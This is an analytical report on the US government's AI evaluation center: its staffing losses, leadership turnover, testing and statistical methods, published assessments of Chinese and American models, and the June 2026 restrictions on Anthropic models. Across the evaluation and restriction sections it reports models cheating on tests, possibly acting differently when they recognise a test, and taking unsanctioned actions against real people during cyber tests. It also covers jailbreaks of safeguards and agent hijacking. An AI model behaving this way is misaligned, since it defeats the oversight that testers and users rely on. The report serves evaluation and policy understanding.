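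The center gets $10 million a year, the same amount Congress allowed in March 2024. If each employee cost $250,000 in salary, benefits and overhead, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. A loan from a federal technology fund adds about $5 million a year, and other agencies can lend staff, so the number of staff could be higher, but the center can't have become a large organization.

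### Losses at the partner agencies

The center has always depended on specialists from other agencies, and several of those agencies shrank faster than the government as a whole. According to Eos, total federal employment fell by 9.9 percent between September 2024 and January 2026. The best figures for CISA come from a chart that a Democratic congressman entered into a hearing record, and they closely match the acting director's testimony, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers probe CISA leader over staffing decisions* (2026).

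| Agency | Part in testing models | Change in staff during 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Helped judge o1's hacking attempts | 3,387 to 2,389 by mid-December (−29%) | CyberScoop |
| National Institutes of Health | Helped with o1's biology tests | About −20% | Zhang |
| NIST | Houses the center | −17% | Zhang |
| Energy Department | Leads on nuclear risks | −15% | Zhang |

Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, said at the hearing that the agency had the staff it needed and that its attrition rate was 7.5 percent, lower than at most agencies. A loss of 998 people out of 3,387 is about 29 percent, so his figure presumably left out some kinds of departure. He would not say if the agency had studied whether it had enough people.

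Many of the people who left CISA would be needed for a review of frontier models. Most were senior career officials, according to Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026). The agency also dismissed probationary members of its red team, according to Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*. Red-team members are well placed to judge whether a model's hacking would work outside a test. CISA's chief AI officer also left in 2025, and the agency had not named a successor by May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Axios adds that some experts doubted how well CISA protected critical infrastructure even before the cuts.

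The administration has conflicting plans for CISA's staffing. The agency's next acting director, Nick Andersen, announced in March 2026 that the agency would hire more than 300 people, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw (2026) asking GAO to examine the staff losses. But the president's budget for the next fiscal year proposed cutting as many as 766 posts. In June the homeland security secretary gave Congress a target of about 2,800 employees. That would be an increase of about 600 over the current workforce of about 2,200 reported in Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure*, although the article presents the target as a further reduction.

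By June 2025 the Energy Department had approved 4,238 employees for deferred resignation, more than a quarter of its workforce, according to GAO. Yet its workforce fell by only 15 percent over the year. Some people may have changed their minds, and Zhang warns that the data may not yet include everyone who accepted the offer. More importantly, these figures exclude contractors, who run nearly all of the department's laboratories and employ most of its weapons scientists. The figures therefore better reflect the loss of officials who would organize an evaluation of a model's nuclear knowledge than the loss of scientists who would carry it out.

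The US Digital Service brought technologists into government, and senators from both parties had wanted to use it to recruit more AI experts. The administration instead turned it into the US DOGE Service, part of Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort. The General Services Administration, which relies on the center's help to evaluate the AI that agencies buy, approved nearly 30 percent of its staff for deferred resignation in the first half of 2025.

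The losses were smaller at the Defense Department. Less than 5 percent of its civilian workforce left in the first half of 2025, and it approved about 6 percent for deferred resignation. GAO does not give separate figures for the NSA or BIS, so its data can't show whether the two agencies most directly involved in decisions about frontier models lost the people they needed.

### The re-establishment as CAISI

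Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators at his confirmation hearing that NIST had some of the world's greatest scientists and that he wanted a "light-touch model" for AI, based on standards like those NIST had developed for cybersecurity. Months later, in June 2025, he renamed the institute. In the department's announcement, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Vice President JD Vance had argued similarly against regulation at the Paris AI summit in February.

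The administration therefore objected to regulation and to what it saw as an overly broad idea of safety, but it still wanted the government to test models. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the center would stay inside NIST and work with other Commerce bureaus. The center would also help write security guidelines and voluntary standards, according to the department's task list, as reproduced by SSTI. The testers' daily work did not have to change much to fit this mission, since their published tests in 2024 had focused on cyberattacks, biology and software.

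The White House gave the center more work in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The center was to join developers in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, drawing on other agencies' knowledge of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It was to lead the assessment of foreign models for backdoors and other malign influence, and to publish evaluations of how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's positions. Its other tasks were to keep national security tests up to date and to hold meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to compare evaluation methods.

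In the same plan, the administration told agencies, including the center, to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. A national security exemption could have let the center hire during the freeze, but the plan provided no funding, and the center's annual budget stayed at $10 million even though the administration had given it a larger job.

Much of the center's technical core remained. Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, and two people familiar with the center's role told Transformer that it was continuing its tests and research as it had since the Biden administration. On May 5, 2026, the center also announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, in addition to those with Anthropic and OpenAI, Quartz reported. Musk's companies had not joined when other large developers signed up to help the institute in its first months.

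### Who has led the center

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, announced her departure in early February 2025. In a farewell post, she wrote that no other group in the government could match the institute's technical skill or subject expertise. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had stepped down at the start of the year, so neither the institute nor its parent agency had a permanent leader at the time of the firings.

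In April 2026 the Commerce Department brought in Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the center, but he held the job for only four days. White House officials had him removed after they realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's antipathy toward the company. A director who has to judge a former employer's products has a potential conflict of interest, but the usual remedy is recusal from decisions about that employer. Christiano once worked at OpenAI, and a ban on everyone who has recently worked for a frontier developer would exclude most of the people who know how these models are built.

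Chris Fall took over later that month. He had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term and spent nearly four years as a vice president of MITRE, a nonprofit technology research organization, according to MeriTalk. He resigned on July 20, 2026, and neither he nor the Commerce Department gave a public reason. A Commerce official said the appointment was always temporary, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. That may be true, but in April the department had presented Fall as the scientific leader the center needed, and it had no permanent successor ready when he left.

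Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became the center's acting director. He had taken office as NIST's director three weeks earlier, after the Senate confirmed him (NIST, 2026). The department expected to name a permanent head of the center within weeks, but on November 8 Raman still held both jobs. NIST employs nearly 3,000 people, so he has limited time for one small office. His authority over the center may also have weakened, because the White House planned in October to have three of the center's senior officials report to White House staff (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Reuters did not have their names, so it is unclear whether Christiano is one of them.

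### Memory and working relations

An agency that replaces everyone who leaves can still lose knowledge of its earlier work and the working relationships those people built. In 2025, NIST's Computer Security Division lost its chief, Matthew Scholl, and the heads of two of its groups, according to Fierce Electronics. About ten other staff members left in the same round of departures. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official who worked on AI, told Cybersecurity Dive that NIST's security research would suffer from the loss of "critical institutional knowledge". A scientist who stayed expected the division to "just do less". The division does not test frontier models, but it is part of the NIST laboratory that the center is supposed to work with to develop AI standards.

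The center's own institutional knowledge is probably better preserved. Christiano arrived before the first tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and much of what the testers learned then was practical, such as how to work around o1's trouble with software tools. Their published reports record many of these lessons for later hires and staff at other agencies. The administration's decision in June 2026 to stop the center from publishing its assessments therefore reduces transparency and also makes it harder for new staff elsewhere in government to learn from the latest tests. Members of Congress began asking about that decision in August.

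CISA also lost ties with industry. In March 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended a council through which the agency worked with companies, and many of their joint activities then stopped, according to Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025). More than a dozen of CISA's senior leaders left at around the same time. A year later, an industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know who at CISA they should share threat information with. The agency was also not among the first to get access to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking skills alarmed officials in spring 2026, even though its job is to help likely targets defend themselves.

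The center kept its access to developers, and by August 2026 OpenAI was urging policymakers to give the center more money and support. But the administration has made the center a less predictable partner. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, then removed the details from its website later that month without explanation. A company negotiating with the center also can't be sure that a director who makes a promise will stay long enough to keep it, or that the White House will honor it.

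Relations with allies weakened earlier. The administration left the institute's staff out of the American delegation to the Paris summit in February 2025, just after Kelly announced her departure. The British and American offices still have a memorandum on sharing research and testing models together, but it is less clear whether they use it as much as they did in late 2024. Transformer suggests that the British institute has since used it more than its American partner.

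## How government evaluators test a model

The center kept testing models while it was losing directors. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It has published only a few of them. One of the most detailed, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), came out in July and also gives scores for several American models. Together with the terms of the center's access agreements and a joint test with the British institute, it shows how an evaluation proceeds from the first negotiation to the final report. Each stage needs a different skill, and mistakes at several stages can make a model look less capable than it is.

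### Agreeing on access

The center's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let it test the companies' models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS task force, and some testing can happen in classified settings. Under the same terms, the center shares its findings so that companies can voluntarily improve their products. MeriTalk reports that the center had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

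Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for a White House that had favored rapid innovation without guardrails. Cybersecurity Dive traced the change to Anthropic's announcement that Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public. NIST later took down its press release about the agreements, so readers have to rely on secondhand accounts for the terms and the count of more than 40 evaluations.

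A developer "may" supply a model without safeguards, but it can also decline to. The center's negotiators have to know what the testers will need, such as the right version of the model, enough computing time and records of what the model did at each step. If they settle for the finished product with its safeguards, the testers may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Companies do have a reason to cooperate. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that technology companies couldn't carry out national security tests on their own.

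### Setting up the model

Developers safeguard a model by training it to refuse some requests and by adding filters that block others. For the GLM-5.2 report, the center measured the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the filters switched off. It tested the safeguards of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as the public gets them. It left the trained refusals in place throughout, so its capability scores may understate what the models could do for an attacker who removed those refusals.

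The center downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, which required no permission, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. The setup takes engineers who know how to run large models, and small errors can change the scores. On mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. An official comparing Chinese and American models couldn't have told that drop from a real difference in ability.

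### From a threat to a set of tasks

Before choosing tests, evaluators need a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI, for what purpose and against what defenses. The center concentrates on cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. NIST's draft guidance on automated tests also starts by defining objectives, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote in a post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that the center should publish what it is testing for as well as whom it is testing with. The GLM-5.2 report partly does this by describing every benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, but it doesn't specify what score would be cause for concern.

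The center used two main hacking benchmarks for GLM-5.2. ExploitBench consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the percentage of 16 milestones the model reaches, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking puzzles, each of which a model either solves or fails.

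Only people who have done such work can say whether success on these tasks would help a real attacker. Test designers without that experience tend to choose what is easy to grade. They also have to keep replacing tests that models have mastered, as some of CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and three American models make clear:

| Benchmark (score in percent ± standard error) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
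|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

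GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as Mythos Preview on PortBench, but all four models scored within five points of one another on GPQA-Diamond. An official who saw only the GPQA-Diamond scores might conclude that GLM-5.2 had caught up.

PortBench is also one of the center's private tests. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. The center's evaluation of V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, suggests how much the choice of test matters. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) used its own choice of tests, some of them private, and found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The center had committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. DeepSeek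 may have chosen to report benchmarks that suited its model, so the gap doesn't prove that V4 Pro was trained on the answers to public tests. In July 2026, NIST started a wider program that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### Getting the model's best performance

A model only produces text, so to test whether it can carry out an attack, evaluators connect it to agent software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. This repeats until the model finishes or runs out of budget. Better agent software or a larger budget can raise the same model's score considerably.

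The center sets budgets in "weighted tokens", where a token is a short piece of text. Text the model writes counts in full. New text it reads counts at 23 percent, and everything it reads, including repeats, adds another 2 percent. For example, a model that wrote 500,000 tokens and read 10 million, of which 1 million were new, would use 500,000 + 230,000 + 200,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens, close to the center's limit of 1 million for each hacking puzzle. Equal budgets allow a fair comparison between models but don't measure what an attacker with more money could achieve.

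These choices make it risky to compare scores from different testers. The center warns that its results on one popular software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, agent software and budgets. For the successor model GLM-5.3, Z.ai ran ExploitBench in three versions and counted a milestone if the model reached it in any of them, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026), which can only raise the score compared with averaging the three. The center's own figures also vary. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in the July 8 report and 24 percent in a joint report with the British institute about two weeks later, and neither report explains the difference.

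Evaluators with professional experience building agents will notice when a model fails because of a poorly designed tool rather than a lack of skill. A team without such evaluators will record the failure as a limit of the model and falsely reassure officials.

### Scoring answers and catching cheats

A computer can check whether an attack on V8 worked. Written answers are harder to score, so the center has other AI models judge whether a response complied with a harmful request and how much relevant detail it contained. In biology, this test does not measure accuracy. Until a biologist reads the answers, a model that confidently gives useless instructions could therefore look as worrying as one that gives correct ones.

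The scorers also have to notice when two tests of the same thing give conflicting results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, in which it had to build working attacks without any stated malicious purpose. An official who saw only the results from the 30 requests would have thought its safeguards were fairly good.

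Models sometimes get credit by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 doing this. Z.ai had limited its own test agent's internet access to prevent such cheating. Someone has to read the records of what the model did to find out which scores to discard. Cheating also matters because a model that ignores the rules of a test may ignore a user's instructions too.

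A model that recognizes a test may behave better, or try less hard, than it would in ordinary use. According to the website Nexairi Mentis, a British institute's study from April 2026 found that models couldn't reliably tell the institute's test scenarios from real use. This is encouraging for those scenarios, but the models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, and newer models may be better at telling the difference. Testers can look for signs of recognition in a model's reasoning, but a model may recognize a test without showing any.

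Testing a model can also harm people who aren't part of the test. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations during cyber tests at the British institute, which then changed its procedures. A testing team therefore needs security engineers to contain the model as well as people who can evaluate it. NIST has since published practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation.

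### How much of a gap could be chance

If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks and the tasks are independent, the standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies by chance, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, or about 9.6 points, which gives the earlier range of 50 to 70 percent.

Suppose a second model solves 68 of a separate sample of 100 tasks. Chance affects both scores, so the margin of error on the gap between them is about 13 points, larger than the margin on either score. The 8-point gap may well be luck. At the same success rates, the testers would need about 275 tasks per model for the gap to exceed its margin, and about 560 per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

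Giving both models the same 100 tasks helps, because neither can get an easier set by luck. If the second model solved all 60 tasks that the first solved and eight more, chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 1 percent of the time. But if it solved 20 tasks that the first had failed and failed 12 that the first had solved, the gap would still be 8 points and could still be luck. Evaluators should therefore keep the result of every task, because the totals are the same in both cases.

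In February 2026, scientists at NIST and the center published a more general approach in AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, or how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Officials usually care about generalized accuracy, because attackers won't limit themselves to 41 flaws in V8. It is also less certain, because the test may happen to contain easier or harder questions than the wider population. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy yet be too close to separate in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work.

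In the table above, ExploitBench's standard errors of about one point are very small for a test with 41 flaws. They match what one would get by treating 16 milestones on 41 flaws, over three runs, as 1,968 independent tasks. But milestones on the same flaw aren't independent, since a model that gets stuck early will miss most of the later ones. The uncertainty about how well these models would attack other flaws is probably several times larger. Mythos Preview's 16.5-point lead over GPT-5.5 may still be too large to be chance after correcting for this. GPT-5.5's 4.9-point lead on the hacking puzzles could be chance even with the published standard errors.

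AI 800-3 also demonstrates a technique called a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. When applied to results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, the technique often gave narrower margins of error than the usual methods, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It can also show whether an AI model got a middling score because it does well on some questions and badly on others, or because it answers the same question inconsistently.

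Two models can both score 50 percent on a test and pose very different security risks. One might always solve the same half of the tasks and never solve the rest, while the other has a 50 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt. After ten attempts at each task, the first will still have solved half of them, but the second will have solved about 99.9 percent. An evaluation team without a statistician might report the two as equally dangerous.

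### Comparing models

A raw score means little to an official who doesn't know the test, so the center compares each model with others whose abilities people already know. It combines results from many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each AI model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

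pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The center finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results and converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and V4 got 800. The gap of 460 points corresponds to about 14 times the odds. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90 percent of the time, V4 would succeed about 39 percent of the time.

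The method is simple and predicts results well, according to CAISI, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. V4 did about as well as the best American models on mathematics but much worse on hacking puzzles, where it scored an estimated 32 percent against GPT-5.5's 71. The overall ranking therefore depends on which subjects CAISI includes and how heavily it weights them. For GLM-5.2, CAISI also fitted a separate scale for cyber abilities, which is more useful to someone worried about cyberattacks.

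It then converts differences in ability into months. V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in overall ability, and Opus 4.6, a model four months older, in hacking. These lags suggest how long officials have before anyone can download abilities that an American company now restricts. They are rough because they depend on the tests and on which models count as the frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index, made by the research organization Epoch AI, and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

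### What the published assessments found

The center's first large assessment under the Trump administration, released on September 30, 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to be diverted from a user's task by malicious instructions (agent hijacking).

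Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The security results support caution about those DeepSeek models, but some of the findings were soon out of date. In 2025, one American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. By July, none of the public hijacking attacks the center tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded, though the American models it tested still resisted longer against attacks that the center's software tailored to each model.

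The latest model tested jointly with the British institute was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23. The testers ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2. It didn't gain the ability to run arbitrary code through any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so through an average of 20.

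The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That one success shows that the model can do it, but with so few attempts, its underlying success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

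Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the center's assessment, published on September 17, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the model's developer. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in that contrast, but the center had already found that GLM-5.2 would build attacks without refusing.

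### From results to a report

Someone who knows how real networks are defended has to interpret these scores. In the Kimi K3 test, the simulated network had no defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had included a route to the final step. The two institutes therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had initial access. A reader without that expertise could easily have taken "completes a 32-step attack on a company" to mean that the model could break into a bank.

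Developers and officials need different reports. A company's engineers need the exact inputs that got past their safeguards so they can fix the safeguards. An official needs to know what the model adds to abilities attackers already have, how sure the testers are, and what they didn't test. The GLM-5.2 report serves officials fairly well. It says the model was "probably" the most capable open-weight model, compares it with named American models, and lists which safeguards were on. Since the halt to publication in June, outsiders have seen the center's scores for American models only as comparisons in reports on Chinese ones.

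The center finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release and published its GLM-5.3 assessment 34 days after release. The narrower Kimi K3 assessment took seven days. A full evaluation can therefore fit into the 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409, but it would leave little time for the developer to fix problems and for the center to retest the model.

### What an evaluation can't show

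No evaluation can show that a model is safe. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task, it has the ability to do it, but if it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used the wrong prompt, too small a budget or poor tools.

Rare behavior is easy to miss as well. If a model does something harmful once in 1,000 uses, 300 independent trials have a 74 percent chance of missing it (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). If a billion people each used the model once a day, the behavior would occur about a million times a day. It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, and that result applies only to the kinds of use the trials represent.

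Tests of safeguards have a further limit for open-weight models, because people who run these models themselves can modify them to remove refusals. CAISI tried to get past GLM-5.2's refusals only by changing the prompts, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

The harm a model does also depends on who gets it and how well their targets can defend themselves. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 similarly able to build complete attacks on its own, and anyone can download it. An evaluator can measure that ability in both models, but someone with the authority to decide must judge whether the benefits of releasing a model justify the risks.

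## The emergency restrictions of June 2026

Twice in June 2026, officials had to decide whether to restrict access to frontier models before they had agreed on rules for making such decisions. On June 12, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models so severely that the company switched them off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners at the government's request. Company statements, Commerce Department letters and a congressional hearing establish the outline of both events. Most of the detail about who said what comes from unnamed officials and people close to the companies, who had reason to favor their own side.

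### Mythos Preview and the first response

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 to a few selected companies. The model could find unknown flaws in software, including open-source code that security researchers had studied for decades, and combine them into complete attacks on its own. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic limited access through a program called Glasswing. The first users were 12 American technology and financial firms, including Amazon and Microsoft, which could use the model to repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic then added about 40 American software companies in consultation with US security agencies. Officials used no legal power to restrict the release, because Anthropic had already decided to do so itself.

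Anthropic was on bad terms with parts of the government at the time. In February the Defense Department had labeled it a supply-chain risk after the two sides failed to agree on military uses of its models, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among the first officials to warn about Mythos, because of what it could do to the financial system. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles took his concerns seriously and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated June 30, describes ten weeks of close work with the government on the approach that became Executive Order 14409, which would put the start around April 21.

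The center was poorly placed to lead this response because it was changing directors that month, and Chris Fall had just arrived. Anthropic lists the center among the offices it worked with during those ten weeks, but Herrera and Nolan's account of the April launch mentions no test by the center. The center's scores for Mythos Preview came out only in July, as comparisons in the report on GLM-5.2.

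Officials and Anthropic then clashed over who was using the model. Some weeks before the June crisis, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 more organizations, many overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 others, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Other outlets named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

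The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released its next model. If that is right, Amazon's warning in June came when the administration was already considering the export controls it went on to use.

### The warning about Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Both were built on the same new model. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that might help with a cyberattack.

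The government knew about Fable 5 before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that American officials, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said that the government had approved the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic made the weaker claim that the company had given notice several times and the government had not objected. Any approval would have been informal, because no agency had the power to license a release.

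According to Transformer, the center had a testing agreement with Anthropic and seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline. Transformer adds that Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. The administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments that same month, so outsiders don't know what the center found.

Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, which they used to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Amazon notified Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the government. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the finding on a scheduled call about something else, and that White House officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent. By their account, Jassy also told Bessent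 that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every frontier model, not just Anthropic's. But an earlier report, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to damage the company.

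The shutdown followed about a day later.

| Time (Eastern) | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Jassy tells White House officials, then Bessent | Two unnamed people familiar with Amazon (Herrera and Nolan) |
| June 11 evening to June 12 morning | Amazon and at least five other companies call senior officials | Unnamed sources (Axios) |
| June 12, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model | An unnamed official (Axios) |
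| 1 p.m. | Government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An unnamed Anthropic source (Axios) |
| 5:21 p.m. | Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic, on the record |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Axios; Herrera and Nolan |

Officials and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. Officials say they tried persuasion for hours. Anthropic says it had no sign that the government saw a threat before the 1 p.m. call, and that the call came without details. David Sacks, the president's outside adviser on AI, wrote publicly that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A source close to the company denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In the same article, an official says Anthropic claimed that Amodei was at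 a wellness retreat and could not be reached. The company's side replies that there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch within 15 minutes. Even by the officials' account, Anthropic had less than a day between the first request and the controls.

### The government's grounds and Anthropic's reply

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. Unnamed officials gave journalists other reasons. One told Axios that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were "hardened", perhaps within weeks. Another blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. *White House's export limits on Anthropic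 linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It is unclear how officials came to suspect this, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it in their talks about the jailbreak.

These reasons required different remedies. Anthropic could address a risk of diversion by screening customers better, and a jailbreak by improving the classifiers. Neither step would help if the government was waiting to strengthen its own defenses. Because the letter did not specify the concern, Anthropic had to work out from conversations what would satisfy the government.

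Anthropic disputed the jailbreak's importance from the start. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, previously known flaws, and that if recalling a product over a narrow bypass became the general standard, frontier developers would have to stop all new releases. When it later tested other models, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the single exploit reproduced it, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

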